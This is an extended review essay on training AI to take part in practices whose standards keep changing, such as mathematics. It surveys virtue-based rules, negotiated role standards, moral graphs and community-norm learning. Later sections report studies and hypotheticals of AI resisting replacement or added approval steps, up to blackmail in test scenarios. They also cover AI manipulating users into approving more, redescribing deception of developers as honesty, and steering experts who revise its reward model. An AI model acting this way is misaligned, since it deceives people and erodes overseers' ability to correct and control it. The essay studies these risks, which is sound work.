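The two-term rule requires little sacrifice if acting well now usually leads to more acting well later. Grietzer calls this the material efficacy condition. In mathematics, he requires that the best work also be roughly the most effective at promoting good mathematics in future. His condition is weaker for kindness and honesty, which people can practise in any activity. There should almost always be some act that is both very kind and good at promoting kindness, even if the kindest act available is not the one that promotes kindness most.

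This condition depends on the world, so it can fail. Suppose the journals in some field publish only striking results, and scientists who report modest ones lose their jobs. An AI following the rule would still report modest results, even though honest reporting would leave fewer honest people in the field. Grietzer expects such losses to be small in ordinary circumstances. In unusual ones, he thinks we should welcome them, because a ruthless optimiser acting in the name of future kindness would probably not produce the kindness we want.

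He also argues that the condition makes an agent's values more stable. When an honest act succeeds, the agent and others who learn from it become more likely to act honestly. An agent that uses bad means for good ends strengthens the bad means. In his example, a government that supports democracy creates a secret police to kill democracy's opponents, and gives the police more funding whenever they report finding one. The police may eventually distort the whole effort. So even someone who only wanted as much democracy as possible might do better to stick to democratic methods.

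The example is persuasive, but the main threat to its agent is something the agent itself created, so it doesn't show how such an agent would fare against rivals. A reader of *Aligning to Virtues*, an essay that proposes training AI systems to have virtues such as integrity and kindness, objected that an AI committed to fair play would lose to one willing to do whatever it takes. Grietzer claims only that his rule is competitive under ordinary circumstances. If many AI systems come to compete for money and computing power, that competition could become ordinary, and the material efficacy condition would have to hold there too.

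### Four conditions for training

Grietzer sketches how developers might train such an AI by reinforcement learning. A reward model, probably built from a language model, would rate each act for some quality x. The total reward would level off as the ratings added up. He thinks this would work only if x met four conditions.

1. Rewarding acts with a high x makes the AI more likely to choose acts with a high x in new situations. For example, training it to give honest answers about chemistry should also make it more honest about its own mistakes.
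2. Where acting well requires resources, and seeking power in general would bring in more of them, there are usually ways of acting well that roughly make up the difference.
3. For every other ability that developers have to train, there is always some way to improve it without reducing x. The most effective engineering manager may be a ruthless one, but a kind manager can keep improving, because there are many techniques of kind management to master.
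4. Developers can use the trained AI to build a new reward model that human experts consider closer to what we mean by x, and can then repeat the process.

Grietzer illustrates the second condition with someone who dreams of being a great stage actor. She could become president of the United States first, and leading directors would then be eager to work with her. Or she could start in a regional theatre, act well, attract better directors and learn from each of them. The skills and reputation she gains are less useful in general than a presidency, but they are useful for acting. An AI mathematician is in a similar position if its funders give it more computing time when it produces good proofs. It might still get far more computing time by trading shares, so it is not obvious that mathematics meets this condition.

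The fourth condition matters most for an open-ended practice, because it allows x to develop. A reward model trained on mathematicians' verdicts from before they accepted computer-assisted proofs would have given such proofs low scores, and experts could have corrected it in a later round. But the AI can also influence the experts. If it produces many ugly proofs in a field, experts may get used to them and approve a reward model that no longer penalises ugliness. Where the standard is open, two groups of experts could approve different reward models without either group being mistaken.

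Meeting all four conditions would not guarantee that the AI would follow the two-term rule. In his earlier note, Grietzer says he is agnostic about whether rewarding apparently good acts naturally produces an agent with this structure. Producing one might require a more sophisticated reward, or some feature of the human environment that developers would have to reproduce. An AI might also learn to care about its ratings instead of honesty.

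### How a practice corrects its members

Grietzer argues that even someone who is sure she knows what is best for mathematics should limit herself to doing good mathematics, because she may be wrong. If she submits papers, other mathematicians can ignore her errors, but if she bribes editors, her errors spread along with her insights. He calls the restriction to attempted good work a filter. It doesn't stop everything harmful, since some bad work also spreads very effectively.

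According to Grietzer, the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright demonstrated that scientists devoted to maximising truth would resort to propaganda, fraud, threats and bribery. Bright's *On Fraud* (2016) shows something narrower. In his model, each scientist investigates the same question and privately receives evidence for one of the possible answers. She then publishes an answer, which may differ from the one her evidence supports, and the community settles on an answer by something like a vote. Some scientists want credit, which they get if the community adopts the answer they published. Others care only that the community adopts the true answer.

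For example, suppose three scientists each test a drug, and their reports count as votes on whether it works. Existing theory makes it 75% likely that the drug works, and each experiment gives the right answer 70% of the time. In one scientist's experiment the drug fails. She still thinks it 56% likely that the drug works, and if the other two disagree, her report decides the vote. If she cares only about the truth, she will falsely report that the drug worked in her experiment. A scientist in the same position who cared only about credit would be on the winning side whichever result she reported, so even a slight risk of punishment for fraud would keep her honest.

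| What the scientists report | How the community decides | Chance it is right |
|---|---|---|
| All report honestly | Majority vote | 78.4% |
| One always reports that the drug works, the others are honest | Majority vote | 80.5% |
| All always report that the drug works | Majority vote | 75.0% |
| All report honestly | Readers combine the reports with existing theory | 81.6% |

If only one scientist reports dishonestly, the outcome improves, because her false reports bring in the theory that the vote leaves out. But each of the three scientists can reason this way, and if they all lie, the experiments make no difference. The community does best when everyone reports honestly and readers weigh the results for themselves. This supports Grietzer, because honest contributions preserve information that other people can use to correct the person who made them.

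Bright concludes that truth-seekers can lie more than credit-seekers, but caring about truth may reduce fraud if scientists have great confidence in their own experiments. Grietzer's list goes well beyond Bright's model, which contains no threats or bribery. The model compares people who want truth with people who want credit, and leaves out scientists who refuse to falsify results on principle. It is good evidence against relying on the desire for truth alone, but it doesn't test Grietzer's alternative.

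### Where does doing mathematics end?

An AI that promotes mathematics only by mathematical means has to know which acts are mathematical. Grietzer asks whether a mathematician is doing mathematics when she picks up her pen, takes the bus to her office or buys amphetamines. The same question arises when an AI opens a programming console, searches for new papers or turns the Earth into computing hardware. If turning the Earth into hardware counts as a step in writing an excellent proof, the rule does not prevent it, because the whole project scores highly as mathematics.

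Grietzer thinks these cases are complex but not hopeless. A practice may have something like the unity of an organism, which makes it possible to distinguish what the practice does from what others provide for it. There may be several good ways to make this distinction.

He expects the line to hold best when a practice has a *support practice*, a separate activity with its own standards for meeting the practice's outside needs. Builders provide mathematicians with offices, surgeons treat athletes, and therapists help couples. A good couples' therapist works closely with a relationship without becoming part of it. Similarly, an AI mathematician could leave the supply of computing power to people or systems that have the job of allocating it and standards for doing so well.

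A support practice can still harm outsiders. Grietzer imagines an AI therapist that serves a couple on Mars and harvests the Earth for computing power to give them better therapy. To rule this out, he appeals to general virtues, such as care, kindness, respect and honesty, which apply to whatever someone is doing. The therapist's plan is good for the marriage but extremely unkind to everyone on Earth. Grietzer treats these virtues as practices too, because a person who cares about kindness tries to secure more of it by kind means.

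An AI needs several ratings, and what it does depends on how it combines them. Suppose that seizing the hardware would allow a proof worth 1.0 as mathematics but score 0.1 for kindness, while ordinary work would score 0.6 and 0.45. If the AI adds the ratings, it seizes the hardware, because 1.1 is more than 1.05. If it compares only the lower rating of each option, it does the ordinary work, because 0.45 is more than 0.1. But under that rule, a brilliant proof is no better than a mediocre one if both score 0.45 for kindness and at least 0.45 as mathematics. Grietzer says that the virtues should shape how we carry on every practice, but he gives no formula for combining them and defers the question of how they fit together.

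### Standards for a role

The people involved in a practice could set its boundaries themselves instead of relying on an AI to find them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with standards that suit its social role and are negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. For example, a journal's AI assistant might have to report every gap it finds in a proof, say when it is unsure, and leave the decision to the editors. Authors, referees and editors could agree on these standards even if they disagree about how much elegance is worth.

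In their view, training on human comparisons already works somewhat like this, even though developers describe it as learning preferences. An annotator who picks the less harmful of two answers is applying a standard of harmlessness, not reporting which answer she would enjoy more. Her choice is evidence of what that standard requires.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume that it knows what a person wants, or that what she wanted in one situation carries over to another. When her options are hard to compare, it helps her understand them without pretending that one is better. It also leaves room for her values to change, avoids manipulating them, and refuses to help her harm others. If our mathematician asked which of her two papers to write up, it could explain who would build on each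 and leave the choice to her, whereas the value learner that was 95% confident in elegance would have chosen for her. The difficulty of Bob and Diana remains, however, because someone has to decide which ways of influencing a person count as manipulation.

Negotiated standards need not follow the majority. Most users might enjoy an AI that reproduces copyrighted stories, but a fair agreement could give the copyright holders a veto. People may also fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this does little harm when a system hardly affects outsiders, because each group can have its own system. One mathematics journal could use an AI that insists on proofs a person can check, while another uses one that accepts computer-assisted proofs. Disagreement is more dangerous when a system seriously harms others, and in those cases they hope people will at least agree on minimum safety standards.

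Negotiation also takes time. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems approximate the agreements rational parties would reach, using rules of thumb that trade off accuracy against effort. This is sensible when the parties would clearly agree, such as that a referee's assistant shouldn't leak manuscripts. But it brings back the problem with simulated mathematicians. If authors and editors could reasonably agree on either of two rules for computer-assisted proofs, an AI that predicts one of them has made the decision for them.

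### Learning what a community accepts

Role standards still need interpreting, and new cases come up that nobody negotiated. In her talk *Alignment is social* (2025), the economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues that AI researchers misunderstand how people come to agree on such cases. She says they treat values as data that developers can extract from individual heads. In her account, people align with their group's shared judgments, which institutions produce. She counts courts as institutions, but also the conversation at work about whether it was all right for a colleague to leave the milk out.

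Hadfield therefore wants AI systems to have what she calls normative competence, the general ability to enter an unfamiliar community and work out what its members accept. Her example is a worker whose employer pays her for each box she carries across a room. If someone puts a vase in her path, she walks around it, although her contract doesn't cover vases. She can imagine how her employer and neighbours would react if she broke it, and how the law would treat her. A robot that gets the same reward per box, and has never encountered a vase in training, knocks it over.

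Part of this competence is noticing what people punish. A newcomer to a mathematics department learns a lot from the questions that embarrass a speaker, and much of it isn't in any handbook. Hadfield also criticises training an AI on a written list of principles. General phrases in a country's constitution, such as "due process", have a settled meaning only because courts hear disputes about them under rules of evidence and argument. Similarly, "a proof must be complete" means little without referees who decide what an author may leave out.

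This is a good description of how standards work in mathematics, where no single person could have said in advance whether Hales had proved the Kepler conjecture. It also explains why one round of data collection isn't enough. Hadfield mentions how quickly norms about wearing masks changed during the COVID pandemic, and says an AI has to keep observing a community after its training.

But an AI can predict what a community will accept without knowing whether the community is right. Hadfield defines normative reasoning as predicting how a group will classify an act. In a field where everyone tolerates careless statistics, an AI that was good at this would predict the tolerance and fit in. Practitioners sometimes have to offer work that their colleagues are likely to resist, as Hales did. Grietzer's rule allows this because it scores a contribution by its quality rather than its expected reception.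 The quality ratings must therefore be based on more than a forecast of approval.

### Who revises the ratings?

Anyone can rewrite a policy as a utility function, and Grietzer's rule is one because it gives every act a number. The argument against a finished utility function therefore applies to it too. Using x to rate mathematical work requires a way to compare an elegant proof with a strong theorem. If designers decide in advance how to compare them, the AI acts on an answer that the practice doesn't yet contain.

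A reader of *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs* complained that "promote x x-ingly" was tautological and likely to lead to circular arguments or an infinite regress. Grietzer replied by citing his two-term definition and the condition that good acts should reliably lead to more good acts. This reply works if we already have the ratings, since the rule is then definite, but it doesn't explain where the ratings come from or who may change them.

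The rule does limit the damage from bad ratings. Suppose x gives elegance too much weight. An AI that maximised its estimate of good mathematics might reorganise the whole subject around elegance. An AI that followed Grietzer's rule and respected the boundaries of the practice would submit elegant proofs, which mathematicians who wanted something else could ignore. This advantage doesn't depend on whether the standards of mathematics are open, because even a realist about those standards should want an AI with a mistaken estimate to be easy to ignore.

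If the AI may revise x itself, its current ratings offer some protection. Quietly redefining honesty so that a convenient lie counts as honest is dishonest, and the AI would rate it that way. The ratings don't protect open questions, such as whether to give more weight to elegance or to strength, because neither choice is bad mathematics. The AI could settle such a question by accident, and could also settle it for everyone else if it wrote so many papers that most mathematicians built on its work. Grietzer's filter would not prevent this, because it excludes bribery and threats but allows an AI to produce a great deal of good work.

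Hadfield points out that aligning AI systems with human institutions doesn't require letting them take part in them, and she thinks people should decide separately whether an AI may help to change norms. She wants to bring something like juries of ordinary citizens into the training of AI systems. A member of her audience feared that institutions would stop serving people once AI systems ran them and human cooperation was no longer needed. Hadfield replied that her proposal doesn't imply giving AI systems such roles, but she conceded that powerful artificial entities can reshape institutions, as corporations already have.

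Mathematicians could apply her distinction by letting AI systems submit proofs and criticise papers while human editors keep control of the journals' standards. The AI's ratings would follow human verdicts. The AI would not be a full participant because, unlike human mathematicians, it would not help revise the standards it works under. Its influence would still grow with its output, so editors might also have to limit how much of its work they publish.

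### Can anyone tell whether it worked?

*Aligning to Virtues* acknowledges that virtues leave an AI more freedom in how it decides, which makes it harder for developers to tell whether their training succeeded. A tester can search a transcript for false statements. But an AI that is honest in the fuller sense also tries to make sure that people understand it correctly, and to check this the tester has to judge what a listener would have taken the AI to mean. If an AI referee's report doesn't mention a flaw in a student's paper, the tester can't tell from the report whether the AI thought the flaw was trivial, wanted to be kind, or wanted to hide that it had missed the same flaw in an earlier paper.

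The essay answers that AI systems will have more and more freedom anyway, so developers may as well plan for it. This is a weak answer, because knowing that a problem will grow is no reason to bring it on sooner. Grietzer's rule suggests a better answer. Under this rule, most of an act's score comes from the act itself, so people can assess an AI's acts one at a time without predicting their distant effects. That is harder with a maximiser, because an act that looks harmless may be a step in a long plan.

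This helps only if the people assessing the AI can agree on their ratings, and several readers of the essay doubt that they can. One asks whom an AI should be kind to and what it owes its duty to. Another observes that virtues make it easy to redescribe a situation in one's own favour, for example by calling an attack on an opponent justice because he once broke his word. Under the two-term rule, if the research assistant redescribed deceiving its developers as honest and rated it 0.9 instead of 0.1, the score for deceiving them would rise from 0.40 to 1.20, the highest in the table.

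Negotiated role standards are easier to check because they can be specific. If a journal requires its AI assistant to report every gap it finds in a proof, a tester can plant gaps in some manuscripts and count how many the assistant reports. But the more precisely a journal specifies the role, the less room the assistant has to do the job well in a way nobody had thought of.

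## What has been tried, and what makes it hard to build?

Most proposals for an AI that could take part in an open-ended practice exist only as arguments and small examples. Researchers have built some of the parts, including ways to collect people's values, learn a community's norms and train an AI's character, but none of their experiments follows a practice while its participants revise its standards.

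### When is a change an improvement?

If an AI's standards can change, its developers have to tell improvement from drift without a set of correct answers to check against. Rankings of options don't help much. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) observe that a preference model records a society's turn against slavery as a new ranking, just as it would record a change in taste. They also doubt that written principles are enough, including those in OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. An AI told to "be helpful" could give a student the answers to a take-home exam, explain the ideas behind them, or refuse so that the student learns, and each response would be helpful in some sense.

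Edelman and colleagues want "thick models of value", which specify what form a value takes without specifying which values are right. Such a model might leave out "acquiring wealth", because wealth is only a means to other things, and might count a rule as a norm only if some community lives by it. It would also include tests for improvement. A new value improves on an old one if it corrects an error, fills a gap, or explains when each of two conflicting values should take priority. Someone torn between honesty and tact might come to see both as ways of respecting the person she is talking to, and could then work out which one a given conversation calls for.

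The main case study in *Full-Stack Alignment* is the moral graph, a method that Oliver Klingefjord, who co-wrote the paper, introduced with colleagues in 2024. In the study, participants considered how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion.

1. A language model interviews each participant and asks what she would pay attention to in choosing a response. Her answer, such as whether the response is compassionate, counts as a value if it is more than a means to something else.
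2. Participants judge whether someone would become wiser by following one value instead of another in that situation.
3. The researchers draw an arrow from each value to the one that people judged wiser, and use an algorithm to find the values that the arrows favour.

At first, some participants wanted ChatGPT to say "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". On reflection, they cared whether the girl could consult mentors with more life experience and connect the decision to her own faith and conscience. People on both sides of the abortion debate could share those concerns. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value had not won.

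The graph can give a different result from a vote. Suppose 100 mathematicians are asked what they look for in a computer-assisted proof. Forty-five want steps that a person can check, 35 want certainty, and 20 want readers to learn why the theorem is true. A vote would select human checking. But suppose most of them also think a person would become wiser by moving from human checking to certainty, and again by moving from certainty to understanding. The arrows then lead to understanding, which came last in the vote. If most of them also thought it wiser to move from understanding back to human checking, the arrows would form a circle. An algorithm could still pick a winner, but the mathematicians' judgments would not support it over the other two.

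The 89% agreement among participants, impressive on such a divisive question, shows that people found the procedure fair. It doesn't show that the winning values were better. The tests for improvement can also favour two incompatible changes. Some mathematicians might decide that they had only ever wanted human checking for certainty, so a proof verified by computer is enough. Others might decide that they had wanted it for understanding, so such a proof is inadequate. Each group can say that its new value explains when human checking matters and that the other group has overlooked something. The tests would rule out careless changes here, but they would still leave more than one possible next step. Edelman and colleagues describe research on thick models as still mostly theoretical.

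They are more persuasive about one common kind of drift, in which a measure replaces the goal it was meant to track. People join a social network for meaningful connection, but the company counts daily active users and its investors look at quarterly revenue. Similarly, a university that wants good mathematics counts papers. Unlike an AI that had learned only to raise the count, one that kept a description of what the count was for could notice when it no longer served that purpose.

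Short-lived compromises can also mislead an AI that learns values from behaviour. In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) describe an employee who values honesty but follows her manager's instruction to withhold some information from a client during negotiations. An AI that updated on her behaviour that week would underestimate how much she values honesty. Tzeng and Dignum expect people to return to their values over longer periods, so they want AI systems to reason about values over the long term. But an AI that waits to see whether a change will last keeps applying the old standard in the meantime, even when the person has genuinely revised it. Tzeng and Dignum list what "correct" alignment would look like as an open challenge for the field.

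### Whose acceptance counts?

Interviews take time and money, and in some communities they can do harm. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, try to learn a community's norms from what it already accepts, without asking anyone to compare answers. They use a language model to turn each reply into a list of numbers, so that similar replies get similar numbers. For a new post, their method finds the most similar earlier posts, usually 150 of them. It then scores a possible reply x by how close it is to the replies that those posts received:

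score(x) = the average of exp(−d²/2σ²) over those replies,

where d is the distance from x to an earlier reply, and σ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. Suppose the answers on a mathematics forum lie on a line from terse to chatty, and similar questions have received answers at 0, 0.5, 1 and 4. With σ = 1, a new answer at 0.5 scores 0.69 and one at 4 scores 0.25. The AI would learn to give answers like the one at 0.5.

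Gerard and Volkova checked these scores on pairs of answers from seven Reddit communities, where votes show which answer members preferred. Without using any votes, the method picked the preferred answer 57% of the time in a cooking community and 72% of the time in a history community, with the other five in between. Guessing would score 50%, and a model trained on human preferences scored between 65% and 80%. The method did better on pairs where voters agreed strongly, so it is least accurate where members disagree about what is good.

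In this test, the earlier replies included both those voters preferred and those they didn't, so the score measures how typical an answer is. Typical answers are often acceptable, but the first computer-assisted proofs were unlike anything mathematicians had accepted before, and a method like this would have scored them low for that reason alone. Gerard and Volkova acknowledge that the scores become unreliable for replies far from a community's usual ones, and say that small, polarised or rapidly changing communities still need explicit human supervision.

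They also trained a small language model in this way for eating-disorder support communities on three platforms, and for Russian-language communities that document a conflict. Three commercial language models judged the results. In an earlier check on 200 examples, such judgments had correlated strongly with those of human experts. The judges rated the new model's replies above those of an off-the-shelf model in 72% to 81% of comparisons, but above those of a model trained to imitate the community's text in only 54% to 58%. They rated relevance and authenticity, so a reply could score well for sounding like an eating-disorder forum and still be bad for the person who reads it.

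Authenticity also depends on whose judgments the AI has learned from. Gerard and Volkova point out that patterns of acceptance reflect active members, moderators and the platform's design, and leave out silent readers and people who have left. If a mathematician gives up a field because referees keep dismissing her kind of work, she doesn't appear in its record of accepted papers, and an AI that learned from that record would take her absence for agreement.

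Letting everyone affected have a say creates a different problem, because many of them may be unable to judge the practice. The moral graph drew on a representative sample of Americans, which makes sense for a chatbot that anyone might use, but most Americans could not say whether a proof is elegant. In MacIntyre's account, newcomers defer to established practitioners, who also benefit from the current standards. If only established practitioners had counted, the early sceptics about computer-assisted proof would have had the final word for as long as they held the senior posts.

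*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes leaving the choice of goals to users and communities, under many legitimate centres of oversight instead of one. It contrasts guidance that a person has consented to with goals that someone else defines or enforces on her behalf. Letting users choose works well for someone who wants an AI to hold her to her own fitness plan. It works less well within a practice, because a mathematician who could choose the standard for her own proofs would have no standard to meet. Each community could choose its own standard, but communities overlap. For example, Edelman and colleagues mention AI moderators that apply a platform's ban on slurs to members of a minority who are reclaiming those words. Both the minority's own usage and the platform's rule have some claim to be the relevant norm.

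The proposed remedies are mostly procedural. Gerard and Volkova recommend consulting the people affected before using their method on sensitive communities, with ways for members to give feedback and to opt out where feasible. Edelman and colleagues imagine AI representatives that negotiate for large groups faster than people could vote, guided by a moral graph of the group's values. They criticise existing proposals of this kind because representatives that extrapolate from people's past preferences lack accountability. A moral graph would let a representative give better reasons, but the representative would still be acting on a forecast of what its constituents would decide. No experiment has yet compared rules for deciding who counts.

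### Can a target stay open?

An AI needs some way to take up revisions to a standard, whoever decides on them. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that a description of human values becomes dangerous when it is closed, meaning that it no longer changes in response to the activity it governs. One reason is that AI systems alter the world the description was written for. Suppose developers train an AI to be transparent, meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. If it later learns to give clear explanations that don't match how it reached its answers, "transparent" could mean either clear or faithful. The developers didn't specify which, because nobody had needed to separate the two. Computers may have similarly separated two things people wanted from a proof, certainty and human understanding.

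Spizzirri distinguishes four kinds of closure, which we can illustrate with an AI that referees papers for a mathematics journal.

| Kind of closure | What happens to the AI referee |
|---|---|
| Parameters | Its internal settings stop changing after training |
| Objective | It keeps aiming for a high score from the same reward model |
| Oversight | Editors stop checking its reports, or approve them without reading |
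| Concepts | It keeps the idea of a proof that it learned in training |

Spizzirri counts a system as closed if both its objective and its concepts are fixed, even if its parameters keep changing. The referee would still be closed if it were retrained every month on editors' latest verdicts, because it would optimise for a fixed target between updates. An open system would revise its own concepts as it worked, by interacting with people, experiencing the consequences of its actions and joining in arguments about what is good. Spizzirri thinks a closed target is often adequate for a tool with a narrow task and outside supervision, but he wants open ones for autonomous systems.

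An AI may not have to revise its standards continuously. Mathematicians' standards are partly closed in Spizzirri's sense, since a journal with a rule about publishing code applies that rule until its editors change it, which lets authors know what to expect. The practice remains open because people can notice that a rule no longer fits and reconsider it. Spizzirri could reply that the editors keep thinking between revisions, whereas a trained AI referee doesn't. But this suggests that the openness could come from the people around the AI.

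*The Specification Trap* contains no experiments, and Spizzirri leaves the design of an open system to later papers. He lists four signs that such a system is working: it keeps coherent commitments when circumstances change, resolves conflicts case by case without a permanent ranking of values, revises its concepts when new moral categories appear, and resists manipulation. These signs would be hard to apply together. If an AI referee rejected computer-assisted proofs one year and accepted them the next, testers would need a view about proofs to tell whether it had abandoned a commitment or improved a concept.

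A designer could also fix a small part of the target and leave the rest open. The fixed part would protect the conditions people need to keep revising their standards. In mathematics, these might include independent journals, archives of unfashionable work, the right to publish an objection, and enough mathematicians who can work without the AI. Scientists do something similar when they keep their methods of testing while their theories change. Unlike Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, this plan leaves the conclusions to people, so the AI doesn't have to work out where their reflection would end.

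Within those limits, the AI could remain as uncertain about the standard as the arguments so far allow. If an argument ruled out one view of what a proof needs, the AI would drop that view without changing its relative confidence in the others. But in assigning these probabilities, the AI still assumes that the question has an answer, so they don't represent a standard that is open in the critics' sense.

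Choosing what to fix is also a substantive decision. Someone who considers peer review essential to mathematics might include it in the fixed part, although mathematicians worked without it for most of the subject's history. A short list of protected conditions could omit something important, and a long one could preserve today's institutions after they stop being useful. An AI with the power to enforce the list against everyone would itself threaten people's freedom to revise it.

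### Who steers the revision?

An AI that takes part in a community adds to the record from which it learns. In the forum example, two more answers at 4 would reverse the scores, to 0.50 for an answer at 4 and 0.46 for an answer at 0.5. If the AI had written those two answers, it would learn that the forum favours the AI's style. Developers can leave the AI's answers out of the record, but human answers that imitate them are harder to exclude. Gerard and Volkova warn that people could also distort the record deliberately through coordinated voting, and they recommend continued monitoring for drift.

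Interviews give an AI a more direct influence. Edelman and colleagues complain that when developers write principles from long conversations between people and an AI, it is hard to separate what people would have said unprompted from suggestions they merely accepted. The same complaint applies to the moral graph, because a language model conducts the interviews. The participants who moved from quoting the Bible to thinking about mentors may have discovered what they cared about, or they may have followed the interviewer's lead. Researchers could test this by repeating the interviews with human interviewers, or with models trained to favour different values, and comparing the resulting graphs. The method would be much more convincing if the graphs differed little.

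Rules about consent may not prevent this kind of influence. Spizzirri describes an assistant that must get a user's approval before doing anything important. Over time the user comes to trust it, partly because trusting users are easier to help, and she approves actions she would once have refused. The assistant has followed the rule, but the approval no longer protects her as it was meant to. Carroll and colleagues' analysis of Bob and Diana suggests that no formula will separate good influence from bad without some view of what is good for people. Edelman and colleagues treat the difference between real moral help and subtle manipulation as an open research question.

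An AI can also affect a revision by resisting it. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, tested whether training an AI to be virtuous makes such resistance more likely. They wrote three constitutions, each a set of principles for a model to follow. The virtuous constitution draws on Aristotle and encourages the model to pursue excellence with honesty, justice and temperance, and with a sense of its own autonomy and dignity. The subordinate constitution instructs the model to obey human authority and accept an assigned role. The generic constitution instructs it to be helpful and harmless.

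Del Pinal and colleagues trained models on a constitution, starting with harmful requests, such as how to steal a grandfather's wallet. One model answered each request helpfully, and a model guided by the constitution then criticised and rewrote the answer. The target models learned from the rewritten answers, mixed with an equal number of ordinary helpful ones. The researchers then used three tests of behaviour that could be dangerous in a very powerful AI.

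- They asked the models whether they would say each of 779 statements, such as "I would benefit if others placed restrictions on my development". Rejecting that one counted as risky.
- In 50 simulated conversations, someone with apparent authority pressed the AI to give up something, such as control of a process or the ability to act without human approval.
- In 240 office scenarios, the AI read staff emails about a decision that affected it, such as a plan to replace it or to add an approval step to its work.

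Models trained on the virtuous constitution gave risky answers to the statements most often, and those trained on the subordinate constitution least often. The virtuous models also resisted more than the subordinate ones in the conversations and the office scenarios. Further training on the virtuous constitution made a generic model's answers riskier, while further training on the subordinate constitution made them less risky. The main results also held for models larger than the small one Del Pinal and colleagues started with.

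These results follow partly from the design. The virtuous constitution tells a model to value its autonomy and dignity, and the tests measure how firmly it does so. In the office scenarios, a model counted as acting against the decision whether it asked its employer to reconsider or resorted to blackmail. Human practitioners often ask for reconsideration, and a referee who never did so would be of little use to a journal. Del Pinal and colleagues say their measure concerns traits that would make a very capable AI harder to control, even if it did not want to harm anyone.

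Even so, some of the models were trained only on ordinary requests for harmful help, and they still became more protective of their own freedom. This should worry anyone who hopes to train good character separately from attitudes to oversight. It also matters for current systems, because Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which Del Pinal and colleagues quote, aims for Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". They didn't test Claude or train on that document. They also didn't test a constitution that treats accepting correction as a virtue, which would be closer to Grietzer's plan. That experiment would show whether resistance comes from virtue in general or from this Aristotelian version.

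Subordination isn't satisfactory either, because the subordinate models were the most willing to help with harmful requests, including weapons, harassment and misinformation. Del Pinal and colleagues explain that an AI trained to comply against its own judgment will also comply with people who have bad aims. In a practice, a subordinate AI would not defend its own standards against revision, but it would help an editor change his journal's standards to publish his friends.

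### Openness and predictable behaviour

Developers also need to know what an AI will do in situations unlike those in its training, and an open-ended practice keeps producing such situations. *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how well different ethical characters carry over to new cases. The researchers used the same method of criticising and rewriting answers, with four constitutions. The virtuous and subordinate constitutions were similar to those in the other study. The consequentialist one judged actions by their results, and the deontological one required following certain moral rules whatever the results.

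They trained a small model from Mistral on 1,000 examples for each constitution, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half answers to harmful requests. The harmful requests covered many categories in "broad" training, and only harassment or only illegal acts in "narrow" training. Before this training, more than 90% of the model's answers on a standard safety test were unsafe. Even in the worst narrow model, the rate of harmful answers fell by about 56 percentage points, so training on one kind of harm also reduced harmful answers about other kinds.

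But the ranking of the constitutions changed with the breadth of training. After broad training, the virtuous model was the safest overall, the consequentialist and deontological models were about equal, and the subordinate model was the least safe. After training only on harassment, the consequentialist model was the safest. On misinformation, the consequentialist model matched the deontological and virtuous models after broad training, but did worse than both after narrow training that excluded misinformation. Developers who choose a character by its performance on familiar cases may therefore choose the wrong one for unfamiliar cases.

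Del Pinal and colleagues also checked whether each model had acquired the outlook its constitution described. They asked the models to respond to 360 statements, a quarter of them typical of each outlook. A model could earn up to 4 points for agreeing with its own outlook more than with the other three, and up to another 4 for agreeing with it more than the other models did.

| Constitution | Score after broad training | Score after narrow training |
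|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 8 | 8 |
| Consequentialist | 8 | 7 |
| Deontological | 6 | 8 |
| Subordinate | 4 | 5 |

The scores use ranks, so they don't show how large the differences were. The broadly trained subordinate model did badly partly because it hedged so much that it rarely agreed with anything. The virtuous model's perfect scores may partly reflect the original model's inclination to agree with virtue ethics before it was trained on a constitution.

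Del Pinal and colleagues suspect that this sort of familiarity matters. Language models learn to imitate many kinds of character from their training text, and further training may mostly bring out one of them. If so, an ethical view that is common in that text should carry over to new cases more reliably than a rare one, even if the rare one is better. Revised standards would then be at a disadvantage. When mathematicians change what they expect of a proof, most existing writing reflects the old expectation. An AI trained on a few examples of the new expectation may fall back on the old one, or do something stranger, when given an unusual paper. The experiment doesn't test this, because all four constitutions draw on ideas with a long history.

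A revision can also have effects beyond its subject. Del Pinal and colleagues cite earlier work showing that training a model to misbehave on one narrow task can make it misbehave much more widely. Similarly, retraining a referee to accept computer-assisted proofs might make it more lenient about missing steps in ordinary ones. Edelman and colleagues raise the same concern about written principles. Adding "but be safe" after an AI has given harmful advice might make it refuse all medical questions, and its behavior under two principles isn't enough to predict its behavior under three. They expect structured descriptions of values to make the effects of a change easier to foresee, but they report no experiment comparing such descriptions with written principles.

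Spizzirri accepts that an open system's values might diverge from human ones in ways that are hard to predict or detect. He thinks people could manage this risk by watching the system develop and stepping in when something goes wrong, as they do with children. But children develop slowly, around adults who have seen many other children grow up. Nobody has comparable experience with an AI that revises its own concepts. Spizzirri also worries that the rules for monitoring it could themselves become closed.

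Until someone builds such a system and shows that it is reliable, a journal could keep its AI referee's standards fixed between revisions and leave the revisions to its editors. Before adopting a new version, the journal could run the old and new versions on the same manuscripts and have editors read every pair of reports in which the two versions disagreed. This would catch many unwanted changes in how the referee treats familiar kinds of paper. It would reveal much less about kinds that nobody has submitted yet, which may be the ones that next force the editors to reconsider their standards.
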